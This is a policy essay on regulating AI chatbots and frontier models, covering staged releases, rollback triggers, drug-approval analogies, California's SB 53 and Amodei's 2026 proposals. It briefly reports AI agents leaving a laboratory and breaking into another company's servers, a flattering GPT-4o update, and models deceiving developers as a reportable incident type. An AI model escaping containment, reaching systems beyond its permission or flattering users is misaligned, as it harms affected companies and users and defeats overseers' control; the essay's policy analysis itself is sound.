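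Hawley's bill would ban AI companions for minors, though Huddleston describes it as a bill to ban chatbots. Her argument about speech also applies to the narrower ban, since minors have free speech rights and a company can't exclude them without checking adults' ages. Her argument about lost benefits is weaker, because a teenager could still use a chatbot for homework.

She prefers less restrictive remedies, such as disclosure and the parental controls that Meta and OpenAI have announced. She treats these controls as a sign that the market is responding. But OpenAI announced its controls a week after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI acted while facing lawsuits and questions from regulators. Companies may well find better solutions than legislators would, but in these cases the threat of harsher consequences gave them a reason to act.

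Her point about benefits is weaker when the danger, as with cyberattacks, falls mainly on people who don't use the model. A temporary block is then easier to defend, especially if officials explain their evidence and say what the company must do to end it. The Garante published its conditions within two weeks. According to Anthropic, Lutnick gave no specific national security reason in his letter.

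### Is dependence the reason for delay?

How long a product has been in use doesn't seem to determine when regulators act. They acted against Fable after three days and Replika after more than five years, both times in response to new information about a risk. Action on companion chatbots took so long because families, reporters and regulators took years to document the harms. The delay was mostly a failure to notice those harms, at a time when few officials were being asked to restrict anything.

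Once regulators acted, their remedies matched the faults fairly well. A company can rewrite a privacy notice or add an age gate without closing its service, so a permanent ban would have been disproportionate whether or not people depended on the product. Dependence would explain regulators' restraint more convincingly if one had wanted to remove a dangerous chatbot, had no lesser remedy, and backed down because of its users. None of these cases fits that description, though Newsom's veto comes closest.

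Replika in Italy is a counterexample. The Garante shut its users out for more than five months, even though they were as emotionally attached as any and many had been talking to the same companion for years. But Replika was most popular among English speakers, so it probably had few users in Italy. ChatGPT had a great many users when the Garante blocked it, but none had used it for more than four months. No regulator in these cases has tried to block a chatbot that was both as widely used as ChatGPT is now and as hard for its users to give up as Replika was.

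## Can a release be kept reversible?

A government might never have to block a chatbot that a billion people rely on if its serious faults came to light while it still had few users. Common faults, such as the flattery of April 2025, appear within days, before most people have built habits around a new model. Slow harms are harder to catch in time because they emerge over months of conversation, while people are becoming attached to the model. A developer can't shorten that period, but it can limit how many people use the model during it.

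### Tools for taking a release back

The simplest way to keep a release reversible is to cap the number of users, as OpenAI did with its waiting list for GPT-3. A cap reduces the developer's revenue and denies the model's benefits to the people left out. They may turn to a competitor without a cap and become dependent on its product instead. A cap on users also doesn't limit how heavily each person uses the model. For that, a developer would have to cap time, as Character.AI did before it ended open-ended chat for teenagers.

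In a fixed trial period, access ends on a date announced at launch unless the developer or a regulator renews it. Users know from the start that they may lose the product, and ending access requires no official action. But few businesses will build on a model that may be withdrawn in three months, so the trial would reveal little about professional use. Deadlines also slip, as they did for TikTok and e-cigarettes. OpenAI kept to its date for retiring GPT-4o, but it announced that date long after people had become attached to the model.

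A rollback trigger is a rule, written before launch, that the developer will restore the earlier version if some measurement passes a limit. The developer chooses the limit before it has revenue or praise to lose. AI companies have made similar promises about catastrophic risks, known as if-then commitments, to add a safeguard or stop if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, found these commitments often vague and thinly justified. He defended them as early versions that companies could improve through use, as they do their products. He suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its rules and whether it settles the questions it left open.

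That is a reasonable standard for a young field, but a company can also revise a limit because it is about to reach it. OpenAI promised not to train a model rated Critical, then revised its framework, and later announced that it had such a model.

Advance notice and a period of overlap, when both models are available, give people time to move from the old model to the new one. OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o and soon restored it. It removed the model again after six months of overlap, and that removal lasted, though too much else had changed to credit the overlap alone. Overlap requires computing power for two models and keeps people exposed to the old one, so it suits a change of style better than an urgent safety fix.

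Data export lets people take their chat history and preferences to another product. ChatGPT users can already download their conversations. Export should make leaving easier for someone who depends on a chatbot for work, but it can't transfer the personality that GPT-4o's admirers missed. A single file of someone's most private conversations also attracts thieves. The studies of protest posts can't show whether better export would have made losing GPT-4o easier for users.

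Outside access to usage data would let independent researchers measure how many people use a model for hours a day and what happens to them afterwards. OpenAI and MIT showed that automatic classifiers can do part of this without anyone reading the conversations. The main risks are to privacy and to trade secrets, which companies guard closely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that even evaluators embedded in AI companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

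Rollback has the best record of these tools, since OpenAI used it to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. The argument that the other tools can limit dependence rests mostly on reasoning rather than on past cases.

### A staged release with numbers

Suppose a developer could offer a new chatbot to 100 million people but offers it to only 100,000 for 12 weeks. Each person has ten conversations a week. Monitoring and user reports together catch one failure in ten, and the developer needs a week to correct a fault after first catching it. After 12 weeks, 2 percent of users would find the chatbot hard to give up. The chatbot has a common fault, which occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and a rare one, which occurs once in 10 million. These figures are invented for illustration.

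| | Cap of 100,000 users | Full release to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per week | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Common fault: average time until first caught | 17 hours | 1 minute |
| Common fault: failures before the correction | about 110 | about 100,000 |
| Rare fault: average time until first caught | 100 weeks | 17 hours |
| Rare fault: chance of catching it within 12 weeks | 11% | over 99.9% |
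| Rare fault: failures within 12 weeks | about 1 | about 110 |
| Dependent users after 12 weeks | 2,000 | 2 million |

The cap prevents nearly all the harm from the common fault and leaves 2,000 dependent users instead of 2 million. But it probably won't reveal the rare fault. Even a developer that inspected every conversation would have a 30 percent chance of missing it, because it might not occur at all in 12 weeks.

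If the developer then admits a million people for another 12 weeks, there is still a 27 percent chance that it won't catch the rare fault in that time. A third stage with 10 million people would expose the fault in about a week on average. By then the model would be almost six months old. Anthropic earned more than 80 percent of its latest quarterly revenue from models younger than that, so such a cautious schedule could use up most of a model's commercial life.

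To detect slow harms, a developer needs a comparison group. Suppose 1 percent of people have a mental health crisis in any 12 weeks, and using the chatbot raises this to 1.1 percent. A full release to 100 million people would cause 100,000 extra crises, and a release capped at 100,000 people would cause 100, but in either case the developer couldn't tell the extra crises from the others. A capped release can provide a comparison group if more people apply than there are places. The developer can then admit applicants at random and track both those who get in and those who don't.

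The developer would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. A cap of 100,000 is therefore too small, although a trial with that many people and an equally large waiting list could detect a rise to about 1.13 percent. Following that many people would be expensive. Those on the waiting list could also use other chatbots, so the trial would show only whether the new one was worse than the alternatives.

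Developers also have to balance false alarms against delay when they set a rollback trigger. If monitoring normally catches an average of two severe failures a week, a developer might promise to roll back after any week with five or more. Chance alone would set off that trigger at least once in 12 weeks about half the time. Raising the threshold to eight would cut the risk of a false alarm over the same period to about 1 percent, but if the true failure rate doubled, the trigger would take about 20 weeks on average to go off.

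### How far does drug approval work as a model?

Drug regulators have managed staged releases for decades. In the United States, a company must notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The early trials typically involve a few dozen volunteers, and the last ones up to several thousand patients. The company may sell the drug only after the FDA approves it, and must keep reporting side effects afterwards. An opinion article in the Observer proposes a similar barrier for AI. Companies could develop models as fast as they liked, but regulators or independent testers would examine each one before wide release.

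The history of drugs also shows why counting complaints is not enough. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people took it. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common, so patients and doctors had little reason to blame the drug. An early trial raised suspicions, but Merck withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after a trial with a placebo group confirmed the danger. A chatbot that slightly increased the number of mental health crises could escape notice in the same way.

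Even an agency with strong powers can find it hard to withdraw a provisional approval. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that a further trial confirm its benefit. The trial failed to confirm it in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Drug approval is a poor guide to regulating AI, mainly because software changes so often. A drug has the same molecule ten years after approval, whereas the flattering GPT-4o was an update to a model that had been on sale for almost a year. A regulator that required new trials for every update might have stopped that one, but it would also delay urgent corrections. Exempting updates would have let the flattering version through. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting a manufacturer describe in advance which changes it plans to make and how it will test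 them. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. That works for a device with one purpose, but a frontier developer can't list everything its next model will be able to do.

The Observer's proposal also relies on experiments in the laboratory being safe. Unlike unapproved drugs, AI agents can leave the laboratory on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did so and broke into another company's servers.

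### California's first year of incident reports

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, but large frontier developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

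*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials ways to check them. This is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing information for later rules. The report's contributors know the system well but are not entirely independent of it. One has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

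The public can't yet judge how well the reporting works, because the state's first annual summary, which will leave out companies' names, isn't due until 2027. The Carnegie report concludes that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports. It also calls for a stronger system for evaluating models.

The law's definition of an incident may be part of the problem. As passed, it covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It covers a model deceiving its developer only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody. The suicide of one user after months of conversation with a model would probably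 not be covered either.

Companies also have a lot of freedom in what they promise. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy. Zvi sees this as evidence that a company can prepare one document for the law and another that it actually follows. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he quotes policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. New York and Illinois have nevertheless adopted similar approaches.

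### Amodei's proposals of 2026

Anthropic supported SB 53, but by June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that frontier models posed real risks to infrastructure and national security. Only selected organisations had used the model. At least for hacking, people learned enough from this restricted use to justify a stricter proposal before any consumers could depend on the model.

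Anthropic's proposal that month would require outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A federal agency could block a dangerous model or withdraw one already released. Amodei compared this to inspecting aircraft before they fly.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law for frontier companies based on five principles:

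1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or authorised outside testers would examine models. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that they could block internal training as well as releases.
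3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Parekh compares them to bank supervisors.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains.

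Most of these powers apply before a model reaches the public. If officials do hesitate to take products away from people who depend on them, a regulator is in the strongest position before release, because blocking a model then takes away nothing users already have. The June proposal's power to withdraw a released model would be much harder to use against a product with a billion users.

The mandatory tests proposed in June would do little about emotional dependence or delusions, which fall outside all four risk areas. Amodei's position on lawsuits matters more for those harms. In a passage Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations.

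Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable.

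The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. The blog adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November. But Anthropic's October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The blog's author also accepts that something was postponed.

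The voluntary wait is too short to change much. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A 90-day wait would have kept the July model out of capability research until October, when the third model was finished or nearly finished. A 14-day wait would have ended by mid-August at the latest. Even the longer wait doesn't satisfy Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Patel's amendment would require public release during the wait, so people could at least learn something from it.

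### Cost, arbitrary decisions and smaller developers

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legally required delay would put each of them at less of a disadvantage to the others, since all would have to observe it, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei would therefore combine it with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would accept that risk. Their bill would pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

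Officials could also misuse a power to block models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about restraining the officials who could shut it down. The order against Claude Fable 5 supports his concern because, by Anthropic's account, the government gave no specific national security reason for it. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal.

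Lawmakers could also let regulators block models only in extreme cases, but then regulators could hardly ever use the power. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote on X that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which attempted none of what CEO Dario Amodei's essay describes. Common Dreams reports that the bill, an October draft, would have let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm, and would have overridden some state laws. Amodei now says that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Bullock called the essay very good but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills.

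Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry more about a regulator approving a dangerous model than refusing a safe one. They argue that scientists can't reliably predict whether a particular model will become dangerous, so companies could use a regulator's approval to justify continuing. Even with better legal procedures, a careful and honest agency without reliable tests would still block some safe models and approve some dangerous ones.

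The burden on smaller developers depends on whom the law covers. Le Pogam says that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let established companies shut out competitors, which is a version of the regulatory capture charge. Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most start-ups. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

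But the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall, so a small company could eventually build one and remain exempt. Anthropic therefore suggests reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do. That would cover small developers with very capable models, but they could then face the same tests as Anthropic with far less money to pay for them.
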